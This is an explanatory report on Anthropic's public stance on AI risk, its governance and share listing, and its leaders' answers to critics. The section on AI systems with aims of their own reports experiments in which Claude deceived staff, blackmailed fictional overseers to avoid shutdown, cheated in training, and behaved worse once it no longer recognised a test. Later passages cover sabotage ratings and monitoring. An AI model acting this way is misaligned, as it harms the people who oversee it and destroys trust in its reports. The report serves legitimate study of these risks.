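# Anthropic's stated position on AI risk, and how its leaders have answered critics and departing staff

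## What is Anthropic, and who speaks for it?

Anthropic is an artificial intelligence company in San Francisco. It develops Claude, a family of AI models that people use through a chatbot and that businesses build into their own software. The strongest Claude models are frontier models, meaning they are at or near the highest level of capability reached so far. Anthropic competes at that level with Google and with OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT. It also tells the public that such systems could cause a catastrophe, including human extinction. When the company filed to sell shares in October 2026, it warned investors of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*).

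### The break with OpenAI

Seven people founded Anthropic in 2021: the siblings Dario and Daniela Amodei, Tom Brown, Jack Clark, Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish and Chris Olah. All had worked at or with OpenAI, where Dario Amodei was vice president of research until he left at the end of 2020. All seven still held senior posts at Anthropic when it went public in November 2026, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic begins trading as a $1.5 trillion company in the biggest IPO* (2026).

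Amodei has given more than one account of why they left. In a 2024 interview with the podcaster Lex Fridman, he rejected two common explanations: that the group objected to OpenAI's deal with Microsoft, and that it objected to selling products at all. He said the disagreement was over how to do these things. He thought it was unproductive to keep arguing with someone else's vision, and that it was better to leave with people he trusted and act on his own vision.

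Two years later, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) started the story earlier. He began as a biologist and moved into AI in 2014 because he thought it would eventually do more for medicine than anything else. By 2016 he was working on the technology's risks and wondering whether to stay in the field. He came to reject the idea that AI carries fixed odds of disaster. In his view the odds depend on which safeguards developers build, how carefully they train a model, and whether they hold it back when something looks wrong. From this he drew the plan for a company that would build AI carefully and induce its rivals to copy good practice, an effect he calls the "Race to the Top". Critics dispute whether that plan justifies building a technology its makers fear. Both accounts come from the head of a company that by then competed directly with OpenAI, which limits their value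 as history.

### Size and share listing

Anthropic took in about $17 billion in revenue in the third quarter of 2026. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a commentator's close reading of the company's prospectus, uses a preliminary figure of $16.8 billion and puts growth over the previous quarter at 45%, a slowdown for Anthropic. It also puts the company's commitments to buy computing power at roughly $800 billion.

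*Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust* (Kahn, 2026) reported that investors had valued the company at $965 billion in a May funding round. In November, Anthropic (2026) priced its initial public offering at $83 a share. Trading began on the Nasdaq on 19 November at a valuation of about $1.5 trillion. The sale of 980 million shares raised $81.3 billion, more than the $75 billion SpaceX had raised in June, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO*. The banks managing the sale then used their option on another 147 million shares. When Anthropic (2026) announced the closing on 20 November, the total was 1.127 billion shares, or about $93.5 billion at the offer price.

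Those buyers acquired a financial stake and very little control.

### Who controls the company

In an ordinary American company, stockholders can elect, remove and sue the directors, who choose the chief executive. Explaining its own structure in 2023, Anthropic argued that these powers push directors towards the stockholders' financial interests. Customers and suppliers can protect themselves by bargaining over terms, but people who have no contract with the company, such as those harmed by its pollution, cannot. Anthropic expected AI to affect such outsiders on an unprecedented scale, with results ranging from better health to "fundamental threats to humanity".

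Part of Anthropic's answer was its legal form. It is a public benefit corporation, a type of for-profit company under Delaware law whose charter names a public purpose alongside profit. Anthropic's charter commits it to developing and maintaining advanced AI responsibly for the long-term benefit of humanity. In its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed for the share sale, Anthropic described itself as "required to balance" its stockholders' financial interests, the interests of people materially affected by its conduct, and its public purpose. Its 2023 explanation used softer wording, saying that Delaware law "expressly permits" directors to balance these interests.

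The two descriptions are compatible. Directors have to weigh all three, and the law largely lets them decide how much weight to give each. A board could hold back a profitable model on these grounds, or release a risky one if it concluded that humanity would gain on balance. Outsiders who disagreed would have no direct recourse because only stockholders can sue directors, as Anthropic pointed out in 2023.

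The company therefore added a second body, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, so that directors would answer to someone besides investors. The trust has five seats for trustees with no financial stake in Anthropic. Anthropic's board picked the first five, and trustees have since served one-year terms and elected their own successors. The trust holds a special share that lets it elect and remove four of the company's seven directors. It acquired this power in steps, and its appointees first became a majority in April 2026, when Anthropic announced that Vas Narasimhan, chief executive of the drug company Novartis, was joining the board.

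That majority lasted about a month, until Jay Kreps, one of the trust's four directors, resigned in May. In early October the pseudonymous writer loops (2026) noted in *Anthropic's corporate structure* that the trust had still not filled his seat. The trust's appointees then held three of the six occupied seats, and the charter at the time let the chief executive break a tie.

Since the listing, Anthropic has had five classes of stock, and most of the votes belong to classes with no claim on profits.

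| Class | Who holds it | What it votes on | Claim on profits |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | The public, the co-founders and other investors | General matters, one vote per share, up to 49.9% of the total | Yes |
| F (one share) | A company that the seven co-founders own | General matters, including the directors whom the trust does not choose, with 50.1% of the total | No |
| T (one share) | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Election and removal of a majority of directors | No |
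| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Certain limited matters | No |
| N | Mainly business partners, including Amazon and Google | Nothing, except where the law requires a vote | Yes |

The trust fills four seats and the founders fill three. Public shareholders have a decisive say only when no majority of the founders agrees, because the founders' share of the vote then follows the split in the public vote. That share lapses once fewer than three of the seven founders have been in their joint company for 90 days in a row. Until then the founders keep their votes no matter how much stock they part with, and Lichtenberg reported that each has pledged to give away 80% of their equity. After the share lapses, according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, the board will divide into three groups with staggered three-year terms, making a quick takeover harder.

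The trust's practical power is less certain. Anthropic told investors that trustees have no authority over day-to-day management or strategy, as Popular AI (2026) pointed out in *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude*. Trustees advise the board and management, and receive advance notice of certain major steps, such as transferring a sufficiently capable model to someone else. To stop a planned release they thought reckless, they would have to persuade the directors or replace them.

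Large enough supermajorities of stockholders can also change the trust's powers without the trustees' consent, as Anthropic disclosed in 2023. It defended this by saying that the trust was an experiment, that few people get such a design right the first time, and that the required majorities would rise as the trust gained power. Mowshowitz read the 2026 filing to mean that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. If he is right, the trust is a real check on outside investors but a much weaker one on the founders, at least while employees side with them. In early October, loops could find no such override in the company's charter and inferred that it must be in the trust's own agreement, which Anthropic had not published.

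The first five trustees included Paul Christiano, a researcher on the safety of advanced AI. The four in office in October 2026 were Neil "Buddy" Shah, who runs a global health organisation and chairs the trust; Richard Fontaine, who heads a national security think tank; Ben Bernanke, the former chair of the Federal Reserve; and the physicist Christopher Stubbs. Mowshowitz concluded that the trust looks like a good governance body but not an AI safety body, which seems fair given that list. The fifth seat had been empty since August, when Kahn reported that Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar had left the trust to become Anthropic's chief global affairs officer. The rules require trustees to have no financial interest in Anthropic while they serve, but they did not stop Cuéllar from taking an executive job at the company he had been overseeing.

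This structure determines who makes decisions and what they must consider. It does not require Anthropic to slow down, withhold any particular model or spend a given amount on safety. The company makes its specific promises elsewhere, mainly in its Responsible Scaling Policy, which links its models' capabilities to required safeguards.

### The people, and what their words commit the company to

Dario Amodei, the chief executive, is Anthropic's main public voice on risk. His sister Daniela is president and chairs the board. Jack Clark, a former technology journalist who led policy work at OpenAI, is now head of public benefit. Jared Kaplan, the chief science officer, is a physicist whose research at OpenAI showed that language models improve predictably as developers increase their size, data and computing power. Evan Hubinger, who is not a founder, leads the company's work on alignment science.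 Alignment means making an AI system reliably pursue what its developers and users intend, and much of the research involves finding out when a system does not.

News reports often attribute all of these people's statements to "Anthropic", though the statements differ a good deal in weight. Official company documents include policies, safety reports on new models, announcements and securities filings. The filings carry the most legal force, because investors can sue over a material falsehood. The threat of lawsuits encourages accuracy, and it also leads a company to list many dangers to protect itself, in language that doesn't scare off buyers of its shares. Mowshowitz found only brief mentions of existential risk in the S-1, and thought the company was downplaying both the danger and its own willingness to pay for safety.

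Amodei's signed essays and his interviews are more direct. He publishes the essays on a personal website and writes as "I", but readily switches to "we". In the November 2026 essay he said he believed that people can build AI safely and added that "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop". This is a statement of intent from the person best placed to carry it out, but it has no standing in the charter, and a successor could disown it. Amodei also announced in the same essay steps that the company had already taken. Because an essay can mix personal opinion with corporate policy, readers have to judge which of the two each sentence expresses.

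Employees also post in a personal capacity, on social media and on LessWrong, an online forum where many AI safety researchers write. When Hubinger gives his own view of the danger there, he speaks only for himself. Such posts are valuable mainly because they come from people who see unreleased models and have not cleared each phrase with a communications department. It is harder to tell whether a co-founder's post is personal. Clark and Kaplan may be writing for themselves, but each also helps direct the founders' 50.1% of the vote.

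### Terms used in the argument over risk

Developers build a model such as Claude in stages. The first and largest is pretraining, in which the model learns from a vast amount of data, mostly by predicting the next piece of text. Developers then train the model further to turn it into an assistant and try to give it the aims and habits they want. Because so much of a model's raw ability comes from pretraining, postponing it is one of the more direct ways for a company to slow itself down.

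Superintelligence means AI that far exceeds the best humans at almost every mental task. Current models are not superintelligent, although they already outperform experts at some tasks. Amodei wrote in November that AI is passing human ability "in domain after domain".

Many of the most urgent warnings concern how quickly the rest of that distance might disappear. In recursive self-improvement, AI systems build their more capable successors. Each new model would be a better researcher than the last and help produce the next one sooner, so progress would accelerate, possibly faster than people can check the results. Amodei said on 30 November 2026 that models cannot yet do this without human intervention and understanding, but could become able to "in the near future", as reported in BNN Bloomberg's *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026). He wants rules to slow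 the process. On Mowshowitz's reading of the S-1, Anthropic's own business also depends on it, because the company's core plan is to have AI improve AI, and it expects to lose to its rivals if that plan fails.

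## What does Anthropic say could go wrong, and how likely does it think that is?

Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) explains what the company feared and how it planned to respond. Extrapolating from past progress, Anthropic thought that AI might equal or surpass people at most intellectual tasks within about ten years. It worried about this for two reasons. The first was the alignment problem. A chess novice struggles to spot a grandmaster's bad moves, and people may have the same trouble checking the work of a system far more capable than they are. The results could be dire if the system's goals conflict with theirs. The second was that rapid progress would disrupt jobs, economies and the balance of power between countries, and the turmoil would make it harder for developers to build AI carefully.

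Anthropic did not claim to know how hard alignment would prove to be. It described three scenarios and what it would do in each.

In the optimistic scenario, the safety techniques available in 2023 are largely sufficient, and the main dangers are deliberate misuse, widespread automation and shifts in international power. Anthropic thought its work would matter least in this scenario, and said it might turn to helping policymakers.

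In the intermediate scenario, catastrophe is possible, but a large scientific and engineering effort can prevent it. Anthropic would look for safe ways to train powerful systems and share those methods with other developers. It expected safety research to make the most difference in this scenario, and built its research programme on that basis.

In Anthropic's pessimistic scenario, people cannot control a system that is broadly more capable than they are, so nobody should build one. Anthropic's job would be to collect evidence that safety techniques fail and to warn people. If making AI safe turned out to be nearly impossible, Anthropic suggested halting AI progress while researchers worked on the problem.

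Anthropic also pointed out that the worst cases may look like the optimistic scenario until very powerful systems exist. Good behaviour from today's models is therefore weak evidence of how their successors will behave. The company concluded that it should act as though the pessimistic scenario might be true until it had enough evidence against it. That leaves open how much evidence is enough, and Anthropic has a large financial interest in how it decides this.

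### A "country of geniuses in a datacenter"

Amodei gives the most detailed list of dangers in *The Adolescence of Technology*, an essay he published on 26 January 2026. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) summarised the 38-page essay as a warning of civilisation-scale damage unless people intervene quickly.

The essay is about what Amodei calls powerful AI, which would be smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields. It could do anything a person can do through a computer, and could work on its own for days or weeks. Its owner could run millions of copies, each working at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed. Amodei calls this a "country of geniuses in a datacenter". He asks readers to imagine that 50 million geniuses appear somewhere in about 2027, and to assess them as a national security adviser would. The geniuses might obey whoever hires them or have strange aims of their own, and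 several of his risk categories come from changing the assumption about what they want.

Amodei thought powerful AI could be one or two years away, or considerably further. He based this on the steady improvement of models over the previous decade, and on AI already writing much of Anthropic's code, which was speeding up work on the next models. He acknowledged that progress might be much slower than he imagined, and wrote that he did not mean to convey "certainty or even likelihood". The essay lists things to guard against and contains few forecasts.

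### AI systems with aims of their own

Amodei believes that a country of geniuses would have a fairly good shot at taking over the world if it chose to, so the risk depends largely on whether AI systems would ever choose to. He rejects the idea that training AI systems to follow instructions makes this impossible. He also rejects the opposite claim, which he links to "doomerism", that training will inevitably produce power-seeking systems. According to that argument, power helps with almost any goal, so a model that learns to achieve many different goals will also learn to seek power, and will eventually do so at humanity's expense. Amodei thinks this assumes too much, above all that a model pursues a single narrow goal. Anthropic's researchers have found that models instead absorb many humanlike characters, or personas, from their training text.

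In his own, messier version, training is hard to control and produces all sorts of odd behaviour. Some of that behaviour will be coherent and persistent, and some will be destructive. A model might imitate the rebellious machines of science fiction, or decide that humanity deserves to die for the way it treats animals. He is worried because a very capable system could go wrong in a great many ways and developers may not find them all in time, even if no particular scenario is likely.

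Most of Amodei's evidence comes from Anthropic's own experiments. When researchers gave Claude training data suggesting that Anthropic was evil, it deceived the company's employees and worked against their instructions. When told it would be shut down, it sometimes blackmailed the fictional employees who controlled the shutdown, and other companies' models often did the same. In another experiment, researchers told Claude not to cheat but trained it in settings where cheating was possible. It cheated, then began to behave destructively in other ways. Amodei says this happened because it had decided it was a "bad person". The destructive behavior stopped when researchers instead told Claude to cheat whenever it could, explaining that this would help them understand the training settings.

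Critics say that such experiments entrap the model. Amodei replies that ordinary training may contain similar traps, which developers will recognise only afterwards. This is a good answer for the cheating experiment, which used Anthropic's real training settings, but a weaker one for the blackmail test. That test showed what models will do in a staged emergency, but it gives little idea of how often they would do it in ordinary use.

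Tests before release may not catch the problem either. Claude Sonnet 4.5 recognised some of its tests as tests. When researchers altered a test model's internals so that it would treat an evaluation as real, it behaved worse. Amodei also does not expect well-behaved AI systems to reliably keep the bad ones in check, because companies use similar training methods, which may all fail together.

He says developers should train models to have a stable, good character, which Anthropic attempts with a written "constitution" of values. They should also study models' internal workings for signs of deception, monitor models in use, and publish the bad behaviour they find. He wants governments to pass laws, beginning with ones that require every frontier developer to disclose such information. He worries most about whether these laws will pass and about the least responsible companies.

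### Weapons for people who could not otherwise make them

Even a genius-level AI that was perfectly obedient would be dangerous if anyone could use it. Someone able to make a biological weapon today probably has a doctorate, a career and a lot to lose, and is unlikely to want to kill strangers. Most people who want to kill strangers lack the skill to make such a weapon. Amodei fears that AI will give them that skill by guiding an ordinary person through the work over weeks, as technical support guides someone through a computer problem. Biology frightens him most because an infectious agent spreads on its own and could kill millions.

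His main evidence again comes from Anthropic's own measurements, which in mid-2025 suggested that models might be doubling or tripling a person's chance of success in several relevant areas. The company responded by releasing Claude Opus 4 under AI Safety Level 3, a stricter tier of safeguards than it had used for earlier models. Amodei also cites an MIT study in which 36 of 38 gene-synthesis companies fulfilled an order containing the sequence of the 1918 flu. More speculatively, he worries that a much stronger AI could help someone create "mirror life", organisms built from mirror-image molecules that existing life might be unable to digest.

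Sceptics used to say that Google offered the same information, but Amodei answers that key steps and practical know-how were never online. He has more respect for an objection he rarely hears, that people disturbed enough to want such an attack may lack the patience for months of laboratory work or may prefer other kinds of violence. He would bet against an attack happening as soon as one becomes widely possible. But he calls this lack of patience or interest "very flimsy protection", since it would only have to fail once among millions of people over several years.

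Anthropic's main defence is a set of classifiers, separate filters that detect and block output related to biological weapons. For some models they account for nearly 5% of the cost of answering users. A competitor could save that money by removing its filters, so Amodei thinks the law will eventually have to require them. He also supports compulsory screening of gene orders, early detection of outbreaks, air purification and faster vaccines, though he expects defence to lag behind attack. He writes less about cyberattacks. AI-led cyberattacks have already happened, but they are much less likely to kill people than biological attacks, and he has some hope that defenders can keep up.

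### Control by governments and companies

Amodei is probably more worried about powerful organisations than about lone killers. Dictators currently need soldiers, police and officials to carry out their orders, and some of those people refuse, but AI could do the same work without refusing. He pictures swarms of armed drones, surveillance of everyone's communications, propaganda tailored to each person over years, and an AI strategist coordinating it all. The first country to build such AI could use it to build better AI and extend its lead.

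He ranks the Chinese Communist Party first among the actors he fears, because it combines strong AI with an autocratic government and a surveillance state. Next come democracies with advanced AI, then undemocratic countries that host large data centres, and then AI companies, including his own. He can point to China's surveillance of the Uyghurs, the drones in Ukraine and the psychological hold that some chatbots already have over users. The rest of his argument is extrapolation, and this part of the essay has much less experimental support than the part on misbehaving models.

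His first remedy is to stop selling chips, chip-making equipment and data centres to China. He wants democracies to use AI for defence, but never for mass surveillance of their own citizens or mass propaganda. He would treat some of the worst uses as crimes against humanity, and he wants close scrutiny of AI companies and their ties to government. He admits that these aims conflict. Staying ahead of China leaves less time to make AI safe, and governments could turn the tools they build against autocracies on their own people.

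### Jobs, wealth and unexpected effects

AI could also do harm even if everyone uses it peacefully. Amodei predicted in 2025 that it could displace half of all entry-level white-collar jobs within one to five years. He acknowledges that people found new work after earlier inventions, as farm workers did in factories, but he expects AI to be different because it is improving much faster, covers most kinds of mental work at once, and will probably be good at the new jobs too. Developers also tend to fix within months the weaknesses that would usually leave work for people. He agreed that AI was probably not yet displacing workers when he made the prediction, so he was forecasting from the technology's abilities, not from employment figures.

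A related danger is concentrated wealth. John D. Rockefeller's fortune amounted to about 2% of American GDP, and Elon Musk's had already passed the modern equivalent. Amodei fears that if the economy no longer needs most people's labour, they will also lose much of their influence over government. He recommends philanthropy, better data on job losses, and higher taxes, possibly aimed at AI companies. He also wants businesses to use AI to do more with the same staff. He sees all these measures as ways to gain time.

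Amodei's final category covers various side effects of rapid progress. Scientists might learn to alter human intelligence and make people less stable as a result. People might become addicted to AI companions, or let AI direct their lives. Many might struggle to find a purpose once machines do everything better. He offers no specific remedy, but he hopes trustworthy AI will help people foresee and prevent such problems.

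### Amodei's odds

Fortune (2023), Newcomer's *AI Kills Us All (with Daniel H. Wilson)* (2023) and Axios' *Amodei on AI* (2025) each recorded a public estimate by Amodei of how likely AI is to go badly. His estimates do not make clear which outcomes he is including. Human extinction, a permanent dictatorship and mass unemployment could all count.

| Date | Setting | Event | Estimate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
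| July 2023 | Fortune's Brainstorm Tech conference | AI "will go wrong" | "maybe 10% or 20%" |
| 2023 | A remark that Newcomer quoted in October | Something goes catastrophically wrong "on the scale of human civilization" | 10–25% |
| 17 September 2025 | Axios' AI+ DC Summit | Things go "really, really badly" | 25% |

The 25% given in 2025 was already the top of the 2023 range, and the wording changes each time, so the table doesn't show a steady loss of hope. Amodei gave no overall figure in the January 2026 essay, but he wrote that "our odds are good" if people act decisively and carefully.

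People quote the 2025 figure most loosely. The interviewer, Jim VandeHei, asked Amodei for his "p(doom)", which Axios explained as the probability that AI destroys humanity. Amodei said he hated the term, then gave a 25% chance that things go really badly. A post about the exchange that day described the question as whether AI "ends in disaster". Windows Central reproduced the post and then discussed a 25% chance of "AI dooming us all", which is a much stronger claim than Amodei made. He gave the other 75% to things going "really, really well". That leaves no chance of a mediocre outcome, so he was probably speaking loosely.

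A year later, Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) set his 25% beside two other well-known estimates. Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for work on neural networks, had put the chance of extinction at 10–20%, and Musk had put the risk as high as 20%. Amodei looks like the gloomiest of the three, but he may not be. Extinction is only one way for things to go really badly, so

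P(extinction) = P(things go really badly) × P(extinction, if they do).

Amodei's public figures are compatible with an extinction estimate either below or above Hinton's range. If he thinks a fifth of the really bad outcomes end in extinction, his estimate for extinction is 25% × 20% = 5%, half of Hinton's lower figure. If he thinks nine-tenths do, it is 22.5%, which is above Hinton's upper figure.

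Estimates also cover different periods. Evan Hubinger's personal estimate of more than 10%, which caused an uproar in September 2026, was for extinction within a decade, while Amodei named no period. Amodei also believes that the odds depend on what developers and governments do, so his estimate includes a guess about their behaviour. A new law could change it even if nobody learned anything new about the technology.

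### How Anthropic rates its current models

Anthropic's formal safety documents mostly describe risk in words, while Amodei gives percentages. Since February 2026, the company's Responsible Scaling Policy has required regular risk reports on all its models, including those it uses only internally. The first, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) for February, reserves the term "catastrophic risk" for the most severe harms, such as "existential threats or fundamental destabilization of global systems", and rates four dangers.

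| Danger | What Anthropic fears | Rating, February 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sabotage | A model with wide access inside an organisation tampers with its systems or decisions, for instance by distorting safety research | Very low but not negligible |
| Automated research | AI speeds up technology so much that it upsets the balance of power, or helps an AI with dangerous goals | Very low |
| Known types of chemical or biological weapon | Individuals or small groups with few resources obtain one | Very low but not negligible |
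| New types of chemical or biological weapon | A better-resourced group creates something far deadlier than COVID-19 | Low, with substantial uncertainty |

The list is narrower than Amodei's. It omits unemployment, government surveillance and cyberattacks. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, called the omission of cyberattacks odd. The words used for likelihood are also hard to interpret. "Low" could mean a one-in-a-hundred chance or a one-in-a-million chance, and for human extinction the difference is enormous.

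The sabotage rating, which Anthropic now calls the rating for misalignment in high-stakes settings, has the longest history. Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) judged the risk from Anthropic's summer 2025 models "very low, but not fully negligible" in *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*. Early in 2026, Anthropic reached the same verdict on Claude Opus 4.6, then its most capable model. In June, Anthropic (2026) corrected the summary of its system card, the safety report that accompanies a new model, for Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5. It changed the alignment risk from "low" to "very low" to match the main text.

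Seven weeks later Anthropic raised the rating to "low". Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reported that the company cited recent cybersecurity incidents. The new assessment also covered Model 2, a stronger model that Anthropic was using internally and did not plan to release. Anthropic was less confident in its assessment of Model 2 than in earlier ones, because its most concrete tests no longer showed improvements in ability. In February, Anthropic (2026) had already written that it was getting harder to rule out that a model had crossed the policy's threshold for automating AI research, and that the judgement was more subjective than it would like.

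Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) starts from the claim that its models are unlikely to have strong "covert capabilities", meaning roughly the ability to plan and carry out serious harm without leaving signs in their written reasoning or actions. From this the company argues that it would probably have noticed a model with severe and widespread misalignment, and that its monitoring would probably limit the damage from lesser kinds. Anthropic concedes that if the first claim is false, many of the later ones fail too. It also lists the possibility that models recognise tests more often than it believes. Mowshowitz accepted that the claim about covert capabilities was probably true for now, but thought the evidence was weak because it came from tests. He thought Anthropic's own argument supported a rating of "very low" risk and that the company chose "low" because it had become less certain,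 a choice he agreed with.

METR (2026), a research group that evaluates frontier models, reviewed Anthropic's February case on automated research and concluded that the company had not adequately supported its "very low" rating, though the risk could still have been very low. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the company disclosed in August that the filters had been off for those chats for eleven months, and it downgraded its February verdict. Such ratings depend on safeguards working as the company believes they do.

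Outside reviewers also had little information. In a review for METR, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed the August argument using only Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review, but it made no redactions and the reviewers did not change their conclusions. They expected future reviews to have different terms.

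### Low now, possibly catastrophic later

Anthropic's share prospectus was much less reassuring than its ratings. The risk factors it listed for investors included the possibility that its models would develop too quickly for it to put adequate safety measures in place, according to Associated Press' *Risks Spelled Out for Anthropic Investors Include Possible Harms From Runaway AI* (2026). This does not contradict a rating of "low", because a risk factor is something that could happen, listed without a probability. Critics still thought it reckless to sell shares in such a venture. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) reported in *AISN #86* that more than 1,000 people had signed a statement on the company's risk-taking, an effort led by their own organisation, the Center for AI Safety.

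Anthropic's ratings cover its existing models and safeguards up to a cut-off date, which was 15 July for the August report, while Amodei's warnings are mostly about systems that nobody has built yet. Anthropic corrected its *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), on a model called Claude Mythos Preview, three days after publishing it, to make clear that some passages covered only failures like those it had found in that model, and "not all future alignment risks".

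In its February risk report, Anthropic considers catastrophic sabotage very unlikely if models cannot reliably do complex technical work and people closely review what they produce. If models routinely do the work of senior technical staff with very little oversight, it considers such sabotage "highly plausible". How plausible would depend on whether the models had dangerous goals and how well people monitored them. A company can therefore call its present models low-risk and still fear a catastrophe, if it expects much more capable models soon.

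The position is consistent, but it depends heavily on Anthropic noticing the change in time. By August, according to Axios, Anthropic was using Mythos 5 and Model 2 "heavily" for coding and other work. It publishes a risk report only every three to six months. Mowshowitz wanted the reports to estimate the danger from upcoming models as well. The evidence behind a low rating gets weaker as models improve, because they become too capable for the tests and better at recognising when they are being tested. After the year's cybersecurity incidents, Anthropic called it critical that alignment and security "mature faster than capabilities advance".

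## Why does a company that fears AI build it?

Anthropic says the world is safer if it builds AI than if it stays out. In his November 2026 essay, Amodei wrote that a company run the right way could leave the world in less danger from AI than if nobody had founded it. This is a stronger claim than saying Anthropic is more careful than its rivals, because a careful company could still leave everyone worse off if its presence sped up the whole field.

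### The argument

Amodei and the company have made their case in pieces over several years. Put together, it has five premises:

1. Other people will build powerful AI whether or not Anthropic does.
2. The danger depends on who builds it and how they go about it.
3. Researchers need frontier models to learn how to make such models safe.
4. A leading company can pull its rivals towards better practice.
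5. Authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first.

Anthropic's case for building AI depends heavily on the claim that others will build it anyway. If they would not, Anthropic would be creating the danger it promises to reduce. Amodei wrote in January that he could not see how anyone would persuade authoritarian countries to stop, given AI's economic and military value and the lack of any way to enforce a ban. By November he wanted the industry to slow down, but he still called a halt "both infeasible and undesirable". He is probably right that no single company could stop the field by leaving it, but every company can say the same, and each one that stays gives the others a reason to stay.

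Amodei thinks the odds depend on developers' choices. He also expects well-made AI systems to be among the best defences against careless or malicious ones, so he sees value in responsible developers having strong models.

Anthropic's 2023 statement of its core views gave the need to study frontier models as a major reason for the company's existence. Some of the worst problems may appear only in very capable systems, and researchers couldn't study those problems in small ones. The experiments in which Claude cheated, or blackmailed its fictional overseers, lend this some support. Outside groups such as METR can study frontier models without building them, but their access depends on the companies' consent, and a developer can inspect and change far more of a model than an outside group can.

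The premise about authoritarian states is a reason to want democracies to lead in AI, but OpenAI or Google could provide that lead without Anthropic's help. The case for Anthropic in particular therefore depends on whether it is more careful than whoever would take its place, and on how much it influences everyone else.

### The race to the top

Amodei calls that influence a "race to the top." He means showing that responsible practices are possible, then using something like market pressure to spread them. The name could be misread as a race to build safe AI before someone else builds the unsafe kind, and he tries to prevent that reading. Rivals can copy safety techniques once Anthropic publishes them, and detailed public reports on risk can help governments and outsiders supervise the industry. Companies also compete for staff, which is the part of the race Amodei describes most concretely.

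Amodei writes that Anthropic has recruited thousands of candidates, many of whom joined because the company was known for some responsible practice. When one of them accepts, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down that this practice was the reason. After a few candidates have done so, he says, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. He has sometimes seen the same effect with customers and the press. He compares it to Adam Smith's invisible hand and thinks people underestimate it because it is scattered and mostly implicit.

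The mechanism is believable, since good AI researchers are scarce and expensive, but the evidence for its strength is mostly Amodei's own recollection. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, likes the idea but notes that candidates who want to fit in at Anthropic may cite the practice because they think they should, which would mislead the other company about what matters to recruits. A rival who knows that Amodei asks for these messages might also discount them.

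Better evidence is hard to find in the rivals' behaviour. Other leading companies now have safety frameworks resembling Anthropic's. The race to the top would explain that, but so would pressure from regulators on all of them at once, as Dubach points out in *Two Anthropics*. To separate the two explanations, one would want cases where a rival adopted a burdensome measure soon after Anthropic did, with no law or public scandal pushing it to do so.

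Competition can also weaken safety. Amodei calls this race to the bottom "very real" and considers the race to the top a powerful way to counteract it. Joe Benton, who worked on Anthropic's safety team until late August 2026, is less hopeful. In *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable*, Benton (2026) wrote that competition leads every frontier company to spend too little on safety because falling behind would hurt it too much.

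### When influence outweighs acceleration

Amodei admits that his strategy has a drawback. A company can do more to raise other companies' standards if it leads, he writes, "but being ahead also accelerates the field". Each strong model Anthropic releases gives competitors something to beat and investors a reason to fund those competitors. That leaves researchers and governments less time to prepare.

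The argument for building therefore needs one condition to hold:

risk removed by influence > risk added by acceleration.

The figures below are invented and serve only as an illustration. Suppose the chance of catastrophe would be 20% if Anthropic did not exist.

| Illustrative case | Removed by influence | Added by acceleration | Resulting risk |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic does not exist | – | – | 20% |
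| Anthropic leads, and lost time does modest harm | 4 points | 3 points | 19% |
| Anthropic leads, and lost time does great harm | 4 points | 6 points | 22% |
| Anthropic stays a close second, and lost time does modest harm | 3 points | 1 point | 18% |

Anthropic behaves the same way in both cases where it leads. The cases differ only in how much the lost time matters, and people's views on that depend on how hard they think alignment is. Losing a year matters a great deal to someone who thinks researchers are missing basic ideas, but not to someone who expects existing methods to work with some care and effort. This is probably why people who agree on almost every fact about Anthropic can disagree about whether it should exist.

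The last case comes from a footnote in Amodei's essay, where he says that the race to the top still works to some extent for a company that isn't in the lead. If following slows the field a lot and weakens Anthropic's influence only a little, Anthropic could be right to exist but wrong to try to lead. But Amodei told a critic in October that, in his experience, the forces behind the race to the top are "hugely more effective" at the frontier, which favors leading. In the November footnote, he says only that they don't work "quite as powerfully" from behind. Nobody has measured how much following would slow the field or weaken Anthropic's influence, and small changes in these guesses would change whether Anthropic should try to lead.

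### What Anthropic says it has given up

In support of the strategy, Amodei wrote in November that Anthropic has repeatedly given up revenue or "substantial chunks" of its commercial lead for its mission. He had listed examples a month earlier in a public exchange with Nathan Calvin, chief strategy officer of the advocacy group Encode AI.

The quarrel began when a draft AI safety bill that Anthropic had shared with Congress leaked. *I take responsibility* (Constantin, 2026) reports that on 19 October Calvin wrote that Anthropic's answer to the backlash was "still not really engaging with the heart" of the matter. Two days later, Amodei replied in a long post on X, where he thanked Calvin for the scrutiny and agreed that some of the examples were mistakes.

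Mowshowitz (2026) listed both sides' points in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*. Calvin had nine complaints. Four were about speed: Anthropic had its own chip design team, had signed deals for $500 billion of computing power, was spending heavily on using AI to speed up AI research, and now had a Claude that "leads" 26% of its AI development tasks. Two were about weaker written safety commitments. The other three were about the draft bill, which would have overridden parts of state law; a letter to Congress that played down incidents in which Claude had hacked outsiders; and a comment that "you can't do safety from second place".

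Amodei answered with nine decisions from the past year that he said had cost Anthropic commercially:

- helping to pass SB 53, California's AI safety law, and arguing for a stronger version
- putting unusually strict biological filters on its models
- delaying the general release of its Mythos models
- publishing an essay called *Policy on the AI Exponential*
- refusing the Pentagon's terms
- supporting export controls
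- declining to sell to companies controlled from China
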